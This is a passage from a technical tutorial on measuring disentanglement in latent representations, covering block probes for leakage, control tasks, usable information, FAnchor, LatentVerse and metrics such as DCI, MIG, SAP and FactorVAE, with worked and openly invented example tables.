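Suppose the two MPI3D toy images in each pair always show the same object, while the camera, the background and the arm vary. The shared block should then hold the object's colour, shape and size. The accuracies below are invented. The gap is the intended block's corrected score minus the other block's.

| Factor | Values | Accuracy, shared block | Accuracy, independent block | Corrected, shared | Corrected, independent | Gap |
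|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour (shared) | 6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Object shape (shared) | 6 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Object size (shared) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Camera height (independent) | 3 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Background colour (independent) | 3 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Base joint (independent) | 40 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
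| Second joint (independent) | 40 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

For object colour, chance accuracy is 1/6, or 0.167. Correcting for chance turns the shared block's accuracy of 0.95 into (0.95 − 0.167) / 0.833 = 0.94, and the independent block's 0.30 into 0.16. The 0.16 is leakage, meaning that the block contains information about a factor it should not encode. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.30 is about 0.01, so sampling noise can't explain the gap between 0.30 and chance.

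The gap is a convenient summary, but it is better to publish both columns than the gap alone. The model scored here kept nearly all the colour information and copied some of it. A model with no leakage and a corrected shared score of only 0.78 would have the same gap for colour, even though it had lost a good deal of that information. Averaging over factors also hides differences between them, since the mean leakage of the three object factors is 0.19 but the leakage for size is 0.30.

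### Why the joint angles need regression as well

The joint angles have the smallest gaps in the table, but the model may have stored them well. Classification accuracy counts a prediction that is one position off as completely wrong.

If the independent block predicts the base joint with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is two positions, the position nearest the prediction is correct only 20% of the time, or 0.18 after correcting for chance. But the variance of 40 equally likely positions is 133 and the variance of the error is 4, so a linear regression has an R² of 1 − 4/133 = 0.97. An accuracy of 0.14 for the second joint would correspond to an R² of about 0.94.

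Regression can also fail where classification succeeds, so reporting both scores covers both cases. If a joint turned through a full circle and the model stored its 40 positions as points on a circle in two latent dimensions, a linear classifier could identify every position exactly, because a straight line can separate any one point from the others. A linear regression that predicts the position number from the same two dimensions would have an R² of only about 0.61, because the number jumps from 40 to 1 between neighboring points.

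For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) defines probe error reduction, which uses a trained baseline instead of a fixed chance level. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of the same probe trained on shuffled targets, averaged over ten shuffles. In the base-joint example, the probe's average absolute error is 1.6 positions and always predicting the middle gives a baseline error of 10, so the error reduction is 0.84.

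### When the shared factors vary from pair to pair

Models such as Ada-GVAE infer separately for each pair which latent dimensions to treat as shared, so there is no fixed block to probe. *Learning Group Importance using the Differentiable Hypergeometric Distribution* (2022) instead probes the split inferred for each pair. It uses pairs of MPI3D toy images with 0, 1, 3 or 5 of the seven factors in common, and trains linear classifiers to predict the factors from the shared dimensions and from the independent ones. *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) follows the same protocol.

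A probe needs an input of constant length, with the same dimension always in the same place. One way to do this is to give it the full latent vector with every dimension outside the block set to 0, the mean of the prior. The positions of the zeros then show which dimensions the model selected, and that selection can depend on the images. Training a second probe on only the positions of the zeros shows how much of the score comes from them.

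When the dimensions keep the same meaning across pairs, a simpler option is to take a few thousand pairs that share a known set of factors, count how often the model treats each dimension as shared, and form the shared block from the dimensions chosen in more than half the pairs. This gives one fixed block for each kind of pair, so the ordinary procedure applies. It requires knowing which factors changed but not their values, so it doesn't break the rule in step 2.

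The published scores from the pair-by-pair protocol are low. Across the four models in the 2023 paper, chance-corrected balanced accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.42. Both papers also trained classifiers for the joint angles, which probably lowered the averages for the reason just given. They report only one average for each block, so readers can't recover the leakage of any particular factor. A table of scores for each of the seven factors in both blocks would be more useful.

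Both papers also measure the squared error in the estimated number of shared factors. This error is worth computing alongside the probes, because a model that always treats too many dimensions as shared leaves too few for the independent factors.

### Posterior mean, sample and scale

For each latent dimension, a probe can use either the encoder's mean or a random sample from the encoder's distribution. Kleinman and colleagues used the mean, which is the usual choice. But the decoder receives only samples during training, so a probe on the means can recover information that was lost to the decoder through sampling noise.

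In a nearly unused dimension with a standard deviation of 1, the mean might be +0.01 for large objects and −0.01 for small ones. Guessing the size from the sign of a sample would be right 50.4% of the time, but a probe on the mean could predict the size perfectly.

Rescaling amplifies such dimensions by turning ±0.01 into ±1. On the raw means, a logistic regression with 8,000 training images and C = 1 assigns a probability of only 0.58 to the correct size, because the regression penalizes the large weights it would need to be more confident. Small errors from other dimensions would often reverse such a weak preference. After rescaling, the probability is above 0.99.

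Rescaling is still useful because the penalty otherwise favours dimensions with large values. A reasonable compromise is to drop the dimensions whose average KL divergence from the prior is close to zero, rescale the rest, and run the probes once on means and once on samples. If a factor leaks only in the means, the decoder could hardly have used the part of the code where it leaks.

### Block size

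A probe with more inputs can use more dimensions to predict a factor. If a ten-dimensional latent vector has two shared and eight independent dimensions, the independent block is therefore likely to show more leakage. For the same reason, two models with blocks of different sizes are not directly comparable. It is better to use equal blocks where possible, or to train each model at several block sizes and plot leakage against size.

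### Baselines

A probe on the whole latent vector measures how much the model kept about a factor. In the worked table, the shared block had a corrected score of 0.64 for object shape. If a probe on all ten dimensions scored 0.66, the shared block would hold nearly everything the model stored about shape, and the shortfall from 1 would come from information lost in compression. A low score from the independent block means little if the whole vector also scores low, because the model has lost the factor.

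Many papers report only this baseline. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Variational Autoencoder*, compared models by linear classification accuracy on a joint latent vector for handwritten digits, house numbers and text. Their best model averaged 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the best earlier model. These figures measure how much information the whole vector contains, so testing whether a model separates shared from independent information requires scoring the parts of the vector separately.

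Comparing the intended shared block with random blocks of the same size tests whether the assignment of dimensions matters. With ten dimensions and two blocks of five, there are 252 possible shared blocks, so one can try them all with 1,764 probes. If the assignment were random, the intended block would have the largest average gap with probability 1/252, or about 0.4%. If it ranks in the middle, the model has spread the factors over both blocks.

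An untrained encoder with the same architecture shows how much information the network passes on before training, which can be a lot for a simple property such as background colour.

The last baseline uses shuffled labels. In the simplest version, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels among the images and repeats the procedure. Test accuracy should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, there is a mistake, such as the same image appearing in both the training and test sets.

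### Control tasks

Shuffling labels image by image does not test whether a probe is powerful enough to score well by memorising, because nothing it memorises about the training images applies to the test images. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a stricter test for probes of language models. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising the labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited something else.

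For MPI3D, one could assign one of six made-up colours at random to each of the 40 base-joint positions and train a probe to predict the made-up colour. If the block stores the angle along one latent dimension, a linear classifier with six classes can split that line into at most six intervals, so it can't reproduce a random pattern of 40 labels, but a large neural network could. The better a nonlinear probe does on this task, the more cautiously one should interpret its score for a real factor.

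*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. Hewitt and Liang attributed any success on random labels to the probe, reasoning that the representation cannot contain those labels. But the representation contains the word's identity, which makes the random labels easy to learn. One probe in the 2022 experiments reached 74.5% on them, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, although it appeared to be the most selective probe in other tests. Similarly, the made-up colours are easier to learn from a block that stores the joint angle precisely than from one that stores it roughly. Control accuracy therefore depends on the block as well as the probe, and is best compared between probes on the same block.

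Shuffling within groups helps when the factors are correlated. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models, where a probe predicted whether a hidden state from one step of the model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer. States from earlier steps led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same step, which kept each step's success rate but removed any other signal. All 50 probes scored higher than this control.

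The same control works for paired images. Suppose most cubes in a dataset are red, and the independent block contains the object's shape but not its colour. A probe on that block will predict colour better than chance. If the experimenter shuffles the colours among objects of the same shape and retrains the probe, the probe will score just as well, because shuffling preserves the relationship between shape and colour. Only the accuracy above this control counts as leakage of colour itself.

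### Linear or nonlinear

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech. On a harder grammatical task, the neural networks were more accurate, and redesigning them made them more selective with a relatively small loss of accuracy.

A linear probe is the stricter test of whether the intended block contains a factor, because it finds the factor only if the block encodes it linearly. A nonlinear probe is the stricter test of whether the factor is absent from the other block, because a linear probe would miss a nonlinear encoding. Running both on every cell of the table takes little compute. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds in a cell, it is worth checking the result against a control task before calling it leakage.

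### Usable information

Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is, and its meaning depends on the number of values. An alternative is to measure each cell in bits. Usable information is the entropy of the factor minus the probe's cross-entropy on the test images:

usable information = H(factor) − average of [−log₂ (probability the probe gave to the correct value)]

For six equally common colours, the entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. A probe that gives each colour a probability of 1/6 has a cross-entropy of 2.58 bits and scores 0. A probe that always gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits and scores 2.43 bits.

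Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy is at least the uncertainty about the factor that remains once the block is known, so usable information is a lower bound on the mutual information between the block and the factor. A stronger probe can raise the usable information. An overfitted probe can make it negative by being confidently wrong so often that ignoring the block would give a lower cross-entropy.

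Kleinman and colleagues applied this measure to their common information VAE, using gradient boosting as the probe. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, so the probe is not linear. The table gives usable information in bits.

| Dataset | Factor | Entropy | Shared block | Independent block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Floor colour (independent) | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Shapes3D | Wall colour (independent) | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
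| Shapes3D | Object colour (independent) | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |
| Shapes3D | Size (shared) | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shapes3D | Shape (shared) | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Shapes3D | Viewing angle (shared) | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| dSprites | Shape (shared) | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| dSprites | Size (shared) | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.03 |
| dSprites | Rotation (shared) | 5.32 | 2.88 | −0.50 |
| dSprites | Horizontal position (independent) | 5.00 | −0.33 | 3.58 |
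| dSprites | Vertical position (independent) | 5.00 | −0.29 | 3.63 |

On Shapes3D, the shared block contains no usable information about the three colours, but the independent block contains 0.37 of the 2 bits about shape (18%) and small amounts about size and angle. Kleinman and colleagues call this separation perfect, which slightly overstates it.

On dSprites every factor is in the right block, but the probes recovered only 54% of the entropy of rotation and a little over 70% of the entropy of each position coordinate. Part of the shortfall in rotation comes from the images themselves. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so the images lack about one bit of information about rotation, averaged over the dataset's squares, ellipses and hearts. The model or the probe may have lost the rest.

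The negative values show how imprecise the estimates are for factors with many values. With 8,000 training images and 40 rotations, the probe had about 200 examples of each rotation, and its score of −0.50 means it overfitted badly. A real leak of a few tenths of a bit could be hidden in that cell. On Shapes3D, the estimates for size were 2.73 bits from the shared block and 2.69 from the whole latent vector, even though the whole vector contains the shared block, so differences of a few hundredths of a bit aren't meaningful. A linear probe with a well-chosen penalty would overfit less but would miss more complicated codes.

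### FAnchor and the trade-off between preservation and leakage

Vo and colleagues, who also developed Hölder++, used block probes to compare ways of splitting embeddings from large pretrained networks. Their method, FAnchor, leaves the pretrained networks unchanged and trains small networks called adapters, rather than a VAE, to turn each embedding into a shared block and an independent block (they say "private"). A contrastive loss pulls the shared blocks of an image and its caption towards their average, the anchor, and pushes the anchors of different scenes apart. The independent block is trained to reconstruct the part of the embedding that the anchor doesn't explain.

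#### Clevr-4

The controlled test used Clevr-4, a set of rendered scenes. All objects in a scene share the same shape, colour and texture, with ten options for each, and the captions state all three. Turning an image grey leaves colour only in the caption, and deleting the shape word leaves shape only in the image. Vo and colleagues trained blocks of 4 to 64 dimensions, with five seeds each.

When the images are grey, image and text share shape and texture. FAnchor's shared blocks predicted both attributes with nearly 100% accuracy above eight dimensions, and its independent text block predicted colour perfectly at every size. The strongest competitors did as well on the shared attributes, but the methods differed in leakage. The table shows leakage for this setting and two others. Chance accuracy is 0.10 throughout.

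| Leakage | Model | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture from the independent text block (64 dimensions, grey images) | Four earlier methods | over 0.90 | over 0.89 |
| | FAnchor | at most 0.46 | at most 0.40 |
| Shape from the shared image block (64 dimensions, no shape word) | FAnchor with the CentroBind loss | 0.983 | 0.98 |
| | FAnchor with the standard contrastive loss | 0.906 | 0.90 |
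| | FAnchor | 0.437 | 0.37 |
| Shape from the shared image block (16 dimensions, grey images and no shape word) | FAnchor, reconstruction error also updates the shared adapters | 0.808 | 0.79 |
| | FAnchor | 0.324 | 0.25 |

FAnchor leaked much less than the alternatives, but its corrected score of 0.40 is still a substantial leak, larger than any in the invented MPI3D table. The last two rows support Märtens and Yau's approach of keeping a view's own reconstruction error away from the shared part of the encoder. With grey images and no shape word, every method's shared text block also encoded colour at 16 dimensions and above.

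Leakage generally rose with the number of dimensions for all methods. Vo and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, which lets a block hold information beyond its intended factors. A low leakage score from a very small block is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would perform with a larger one. Very small blocks can also cause leakage. If the shared block is too small to hold texture, the reconstruction loss pushes texture into the independent block.

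#### VGGSounder

The second test used real video clips from VGGSounder, where human annotators had marked each of 309 kinds of event as audible, visible or both. This gives one set of shared labels and two sets of independent ones. Vo and colleagues trained each model with several settings and plotted its score on the independent labels against its score on the shared labels.

Across all models, the better an independent block predicted its own labels, the better it also predicted the shared labels, which it should not encode. Vo and colleagues varied FAnchor's weight on spreading the anchors apart, from 1 to 128, and this moved the model along the same trend. Their tests on Clevr-4 suggest this happens because a higher weight makes the shared block lose some shared information, which the independent block then stores because the reconstruction needs it.

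Part of the diagonal probably comes from the labels rather than the models. One storm clip has "thunder" and "wind noise" as audible-only labels and "raining" as a shared label. When Vo and colleagues looked up its five nearest neighbours in FAnchor's independent audio block, all five had the label "raining". Rain and thunder occur together, so a block that represents thunder will predict rain. Controls that shuffle labels within groups could be used to estimate how much of the leakage comes from this co-occurrence.

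On data like these, a model's score depends on where its settings place it along the line, so it is fairer to train each method with a range of settings and compare methods at equal leakage. Compared this way, FAnchor predicted the audible-only labels slightly better than two related methods, DisentangledSSL and its jointly trained variant. A fourth method, RePercENT, predicted independent labels best but leaked most. Each of its independent blocks had 256 dimensions, compared with 64 for FAnchor, so block size may explain some of the difference.

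The probes on the shared blocks also had inputs of different sizes. For the earlier methods, the probe received the audio and video shared blocks side by side, while for FAnchor it received only the anchor, which has half as many dimensions. A longer input makes it easier for a probe to find both information that belongs in the shared block and information that doesn't. FAnchor's lower leakage there is plausible given the Clevr-4 results, but the comparison overstates the difference if the extra dimensions raised the earlier methods' leakage scores.

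### LatentVerse

*Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentVerse, a web and command-line tool that runs many of these tests on any table of latent vectors. Its probes range from a linear model to a five-layer neural network, each with three-fold cross-validation and a comparison with random guessing. It can also add noise to the latent vectors and record how quickly the scores fall. If the user doesn't rescale the vectors first, this would reveal a factor stored only in a nearly unused dimension.

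Given embeddings from two kinds of data, LatentVerse trains a small model to divide them into shared and independent parts, then probes each part. In a simulation with known factors, information about the shared labels was mostly in the shared part, and each independent label was easiest to predict from its own part. On heart recordings and heart scans from UK Biobank, a large medical database, biological sex showed up most clearly in the shared part. The correct split is unknown for real data, so we can't tell whether such a result reflects a fact about the heart or a mistake by the model that divides the embeddings.

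The heart data also show why accuracy can be misleading when a label is rare. Probes for pulmonary hypertension had high accuracy whatever their quality, because most participants don't have the disease and a probe can predict that nobody does. For such labels, Alafrange and colleagues recommend AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random participant with the disease above a random participant without it. Balanced accuracy also solves this problem.

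Three researchers tried the tool. They found it quick and readable but could not trace a result back to the individual samples behind it, and one said the reports "take some trust". Alafrange and colleagues have since added an export of per-sample results. Three users are too few to show much about how well the tool works in general, but their complaint applies to any table of probe scores. Publishing the blocks, the data split and the predictions with the table lets others check the scores.

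### What a linear probe misses

A linear probe misses any factor that the model encodes in a sufficiently nonlinear form. Alafrange and colleagues simulated latent vectors with ten classes that depended on interactions between dimensions. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.11, where chance was 0.10, while a five-layer network reached 0.44. Judged by linear scores alone, a latent block like this would appear to contain almost no information about the classes.

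The reference ambiguity can also make a factor seem absent. In the earlier example, where a model stores the base-joint angle forwards for two camera heights and backwards for the third, a linear regression on the independent block recovers the angle perfectly within each height, but a single regression over all the images has an R² of only 0.11. If a factor has two values and the model swaps their codes in half of the images according to a shared factor, even a nonlinear probe on the independent block does no better than guessing, although the full latent vector still determines the factor.

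With labels, this problem is easy to detect by training the probe on images with one camera height and testing it on the others. If the code means the same thing at every height, the score hardly changes. In the example, a regression trained where the code runs forwards has an R² of −3 where it runs backwards, far worse than always predicting the average angle. This test takes three extra probes per factor and is probably the most useful addition to the standard table for a model trained with a fixed pairing.

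A probe also can't detect a factor that nobody has labelled. In MPI3D toy, the seven labelled factors determine every image, so the table covers every factor. In photographs from a real rig, information about drifting light or a slightly loose camera could be in either block without affecting any score. A high score doesn't show that the decoder uses the information the probe has found.

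## Scoring single latent dimensions: DCI, MIG and related measures

A block probe can show that the shared block encodes camera height, but not whether that information is in one dimension or spread across several. The difference matters to anyone who wants to raise the camera by changing one latent value. DCI, MIG, SAP and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores compare single latent dimensions with single factors. They all need factor labels, and they can give very different results for the same model.

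### DCI

DCI is a set of three scores for disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I). Eastwood and Williams proposed them in 2018. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) restated the formulas and added two more scores.

The calculation starts with probes that predict each factor from all the latent dimensions at once. Eastwood and Williams used either a Lasso (a linear regression that sets unhelpful weights to zero) or a random forest (an average of many decision trees). The next step is to measure how much each factor's probe relied on each dimension, for example by the size of that dimension's weight. These importances go into a matrix R with one row per latent dimension and one column per factor, scaled so that every column sums to 1.

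With K factors and L dimensions, the scores for dimension i and factor j are:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is Rᵢⱼ divided by the sum of row i

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

Dᵢ and Cⱼ are each 1 minus an entropy. Dᵢ is 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Cⱼ is 1 if only one dimension helps to predict the factor. D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each row's share of the total importance, and C is the plain average of the Cⱼ. Informativeness is 1 minus the probes' average prediction error.

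A dimension with importances 0.9 and 0.1 over two factors has an entropy of 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, so its disentanglement is 0.53. Here it is as part of a complete example with invented importances:

| | Camera height | Background colour | Dᵢ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 |

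The weighted average gives D = 0.77. Each column has the entries 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so C = 0.70.

The logarithm's base depends on the number of factors, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. If dimension 1 came from a model of all seven MPI3D factors and had no importance for the other five, its disentanglement would be 0.83 instead of 0.53, even though it would still mix the same two factors in the same proportions.

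### MIG and SAP

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, needs no probe. For each factor, it takes the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy:

MIG = average over factors of (I_best − I_second) / H(factor)

Object colour in MPI3D has six equally common values, so its entropy is 2.585 bits. If the best dimension has 1.6 bits of mutual information with colour and the next best has 0.4, the mutual information gap (MIG) for colour is (1.6 − 0.4) / 2.585 = 0.46.

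Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best dimension's mutual information with a factor so that the score falls when the axes are rotated and several dimensions each carry some information about the factor. The score also falls when a second dimension duplicates information that the first already holds.

The estimate depends on whether it uses the encoder's means or random samples. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes both and reports lower values for samples, because sampling adds noise.

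Kumar and colleagues proposed the Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). It also subtracts the second-best dimension's score from the best one's, but it scores each dimension by how well it predicts the factor instead of how much information it carries about the factor. For a continuous factor, a dimension's score is the R² of a straight-line fit. For a discrete factor, it is the balanced accuracy of a classifier that cuts the dimension's range at one or more thresholds. An inactive dimension scores 0.

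A perfect model therefore can't reach 1 on MPI3D. A classifier using a dimension that contains no information about object size is still right half the time, so the largest possible gap for size is 0.5 when at least two dimensions are active. The limit is 0.83 for colour and shape, and 0.67 for camera height and background colour. If the two joints are scored by regression, a perfect seven-dimensional encoder scores about 0.79.

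Neither SAP nor MIG measures whether a dimension also encodes other factors. Kumar and colleagues point this out for SAP, and *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) classifies both as measures of completeness for this reason.

### The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores

These two scores test what happens to the latent dimensions when one factor stays fixed. Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score with the β-VAE. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a standard version:

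1. Pick a factor at random, and draw two batches of 64 images in which it has the same value throughout while the others vary.
2. Encode both batches and add up the absolute differences between them, separately for each latent dimension.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from these sums which factor was fixed. Its accuracy is the score.

If only one factor lacks a dimension of its own, the classifier can still identify that factor by elimination, since none of the other factors' dimensions will have stayed constant. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) lists this among the score's weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to how the classifier is trained.

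Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) to avoid both problems. It works like this:

1. Draw one batch with a single factor fixed.
2. Divide each dimension's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole dataset, and note the dimension with the lowest ratio.
3. Repeat for many batches, then assign each dimension to the factor it most often went with.
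4. Draw new batches and use these assignments to guess the fixed factor. The share of correct guesses is the score.

Settings vary between papers. *A Sober Look* first drops every dimension whose variance is below 0.05 and uses batches of 64. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200, with 800 batches for the votes and 800 for the test.

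Guessing gives a score of 1/7, or about 0.14, on MPI3D. Carbonneau, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, suggest rescaling both scores to account for this. The chance correction used for probes lowers a FactorVAE score of 0.50 on MPI3D to 0.42.

### Three flawed encoders

The scores are easiest to tell apart on encoders whose faults we know. Consider three, each with two factors and almost no noise.

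- Turned axes: two independent Gaussian factors, with the latent axes rotated by 30 degrees, so each dimension mixes both factors.
- Spread factors: object colour and object shape, each in its own pair of dimensions. The six colours sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, tilted by 15 degrees so that both dimensions of the pair take the same six values. Shape works the same way.
- Merged factors: camera height and background colour packed into one dimension as nine positions in a row, with every other dimension inactive.

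| Score | What it measures | Turned axes | Spread factors | Merged factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | Does each dimension serve one factor? | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | Does one dimension hold each factor? | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness | Can a probe recover the factors at all? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | How far is the best dimension ahead, in information? | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
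| SAP | How far is it ahead, in prediction? | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| BetaVAE | Can a classifier tell which factor stayed fixed? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | Does fixing a factor pick out a dimension of its own? | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The DCI scores apply when the probe is linear for the rotated axes and tree-based for the merged factors. The MIG of 0.15 applies when the Gaussian factors are divided into 40 equally likely bins.

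The BetaVAE score is perfect for all three encoders, although none has one dimension per factor. The FactorVAE score detects only the merged factors. When the axes are rotated by 30 degrees, fixing a factor reduces one dimension's variance to a quarter and the other's to three quarters, so the lowest-variance dimension always identifies the factor. Chen and colleagues list the FactorVAE score as able to detect misaligned axes, but in this example it does so only near 45 degrees, where the two variances are equal.

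*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) offers versions of MIG and the FactorVAE score for cases where rotated axes are acceptable. They first estimate each factor's direction in latent space, then project onto those directions, which would undo the rotation in this example. These versions test whether the factors have separate directions, regardless of whether those directions line up with the latent axes.

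### Scoring a block instead of a dimension

Suppose a model's shared block is meant to contain object colour and shape, and it stores both as in the spread example. A linear classifier on the block identifies every colour, as it did for joint positions stored on a circle, so the block probe gives a perfect score. But the MIG is 0, so someone who selected models by MIG would reject this one, although it splits the factors perfectly.

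A model can also get a fairly high MIG when its split is wrong. The GVAE that Tran and colleagues examined stored object colour in the background block, yet its MIG was 0.55.

Kumar and colleagues foresaw the first problem. They note that a low SAP doesn't rule out good disentanglement if two dimensions both follow the same factor, and suggest grouping correlated dimensions and scoring the groups. For a model with two blocks, the blocks are the obvious groups. Slavutsky and colleagues use a block version of MIG, where y is a label that the block w should contain and the block z should not:

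MIG(w; z) = (I(y; w) − I(y; z)) / H(y)

If the shared block has 2.4 bits about object colour and the independent block has 0.4, this gives 2.0 / 2.585 = 0.77. The result is negative if most of the information is in the wrong block, so this version would reveal the GVAE's mistake. It requires estimating information from several dimensions at once, which is harder than estimating it from one. Slavutsky and colleagues used two estimators, which gave different values but ranked the models consistently.

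### DCI-ES: probe capacity and code size

Eastwood and colleagues noticed that informativeness depends on how powerful the probe is. Two latent codes may contain the same information, but extracting it from one may take a much larger network. They therefore added a score for explicitness (E), which measures how easily a probe can use the information.

To compute it, train probes of increasing capacity, such as random forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot the test loss against capacity. Measure the area between this curve and the code's own lowest loss, and compare it with a reference triangle:

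E = 1 − area / (½ × range of capacities × (baseline loss − best possible loss))

Suppose the capacities are 1, 2 and 3, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. If a code's losses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the area under the loss curve is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so E = 0.70. A code that already reaches its lowest loss with the smallest probe has E = 1. The other new score, size, is S = K/L, which is 0.7 for a ten-dimensional code of the seven MPI3D factors.

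They tested several codes on the real-camera version of MPI3D. "Mixed labels" are the true factors, linearly mixed so that every dimension contains a little of each.

| Code | Probe | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels | Neural network | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | Neural network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | Neural network | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
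| β-VAE | Random forest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Raw pixels | Random forest | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The mixed labels have almost the same D as the VAE, but a linear probe can recover every factor from them. For someone who only wants to train classifiers on the code, E is the useful score and D would be misleading. Across 30 trained autoencoders, E had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on 14 simple tasks, while D and C were much weaker predictors.

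Raw pixels get twice the disentanglement score (D) of a β-VAE when D is computed from a random forest's importances. This is probably because an image has thousands of pixels, so the trees can predict the background colour from a few background pixels and an arm position from others. Most of the pixels that the forest uses then mainly help predict one factor. Raw pixels are not a disentangled representation, so a high D from a large code may not mean that the code is disentangled.

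Code size also affects the other scores. For ordinary autoencoders, the I score rose from 0.75 with five dimensions to 1.0 with 100, and the E score rose from 0.74 to 0.90. Part of the increase arises because probes do better with more inputs, as they do with larger blocks. Eastwood and colleagues also found that E depends on whether capacity is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale, although the ranking of codes mostly stayed the same.

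### Testing the scores on constructed encoders

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, extended this kind of check to many more cases. They drew known factors at random and built the latent vectors by formula instead of training models. The formulas copied, mixed or duplicated the factors, dropped some, or replaced them all with noise. The right answer is therefore known in advance, so a wrong score must come from a flaw in the measure. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

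They concentrate on DCI disentanglement, the R² of a regression, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC pairs each factor with a different latent dimension, chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations. Theoretical work on identifiability often uses it. Of 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

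#### Noise

When the latent vectors were pure noise, with as many dimensions as factors, MCC was 0.83 with two samples per dimension and about 0.3 with ten. With few samples, some dimension will correlate with any given factor by chance, and MCC selects the strongest of these correlations. R² stayed near 0 throughout because it is measured on held-out data. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce.

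Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of dimensions to samples controls the problem, and advise against MCC when it exceeds 0.1. In their own derivation, however, the number of samples matters far more than the ratio. Their approximate lower bound for noise is √(2 log m / n), for m dimensions and n samples. The values they list fit m = 10, so a ratio of one half corresponds to 20 samples and a bound of 0.48. With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the bound is 0.08. The measured 0.83 is also well above 0.48, which they attribute to the approximation being loose for small samples, so the exact figure is less reliable than the warning.

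For a ten-dimensional VAE scored on 2,000 labelled images, the bound is 0.05 and noise is a minor problem, but it becomes serious with only 50 hand-labelled photographs.

#### Extra dimensions

In another test, every latent dimension was a linear mixture of all the factors. A good disentanglement score should stay low no matter how many such mixtures there are, but DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42, with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors, to about 0.80 with ten times as many. With 50 mixtures of five factors, some will happen to be mostly one factor, and a probe that favours a few inputs will use those. This is probably the same effect seen with raw pixels.

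Extra dimensions can also lower a score that should stay high. When each factor was spread over its own group of dimensions, as in the hexagon example, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. DCI disentanglement is therefore the better of the two for a model whose blocks have more dimensions than factors.

#### Dropped factors

The paper seems to contradict itself about whether DCI disentanglement penalizes a missing factor. According to one caption, the score is perfect when the encoder has lost nine of ten factors, but according to two others, it falls as factors disappear.

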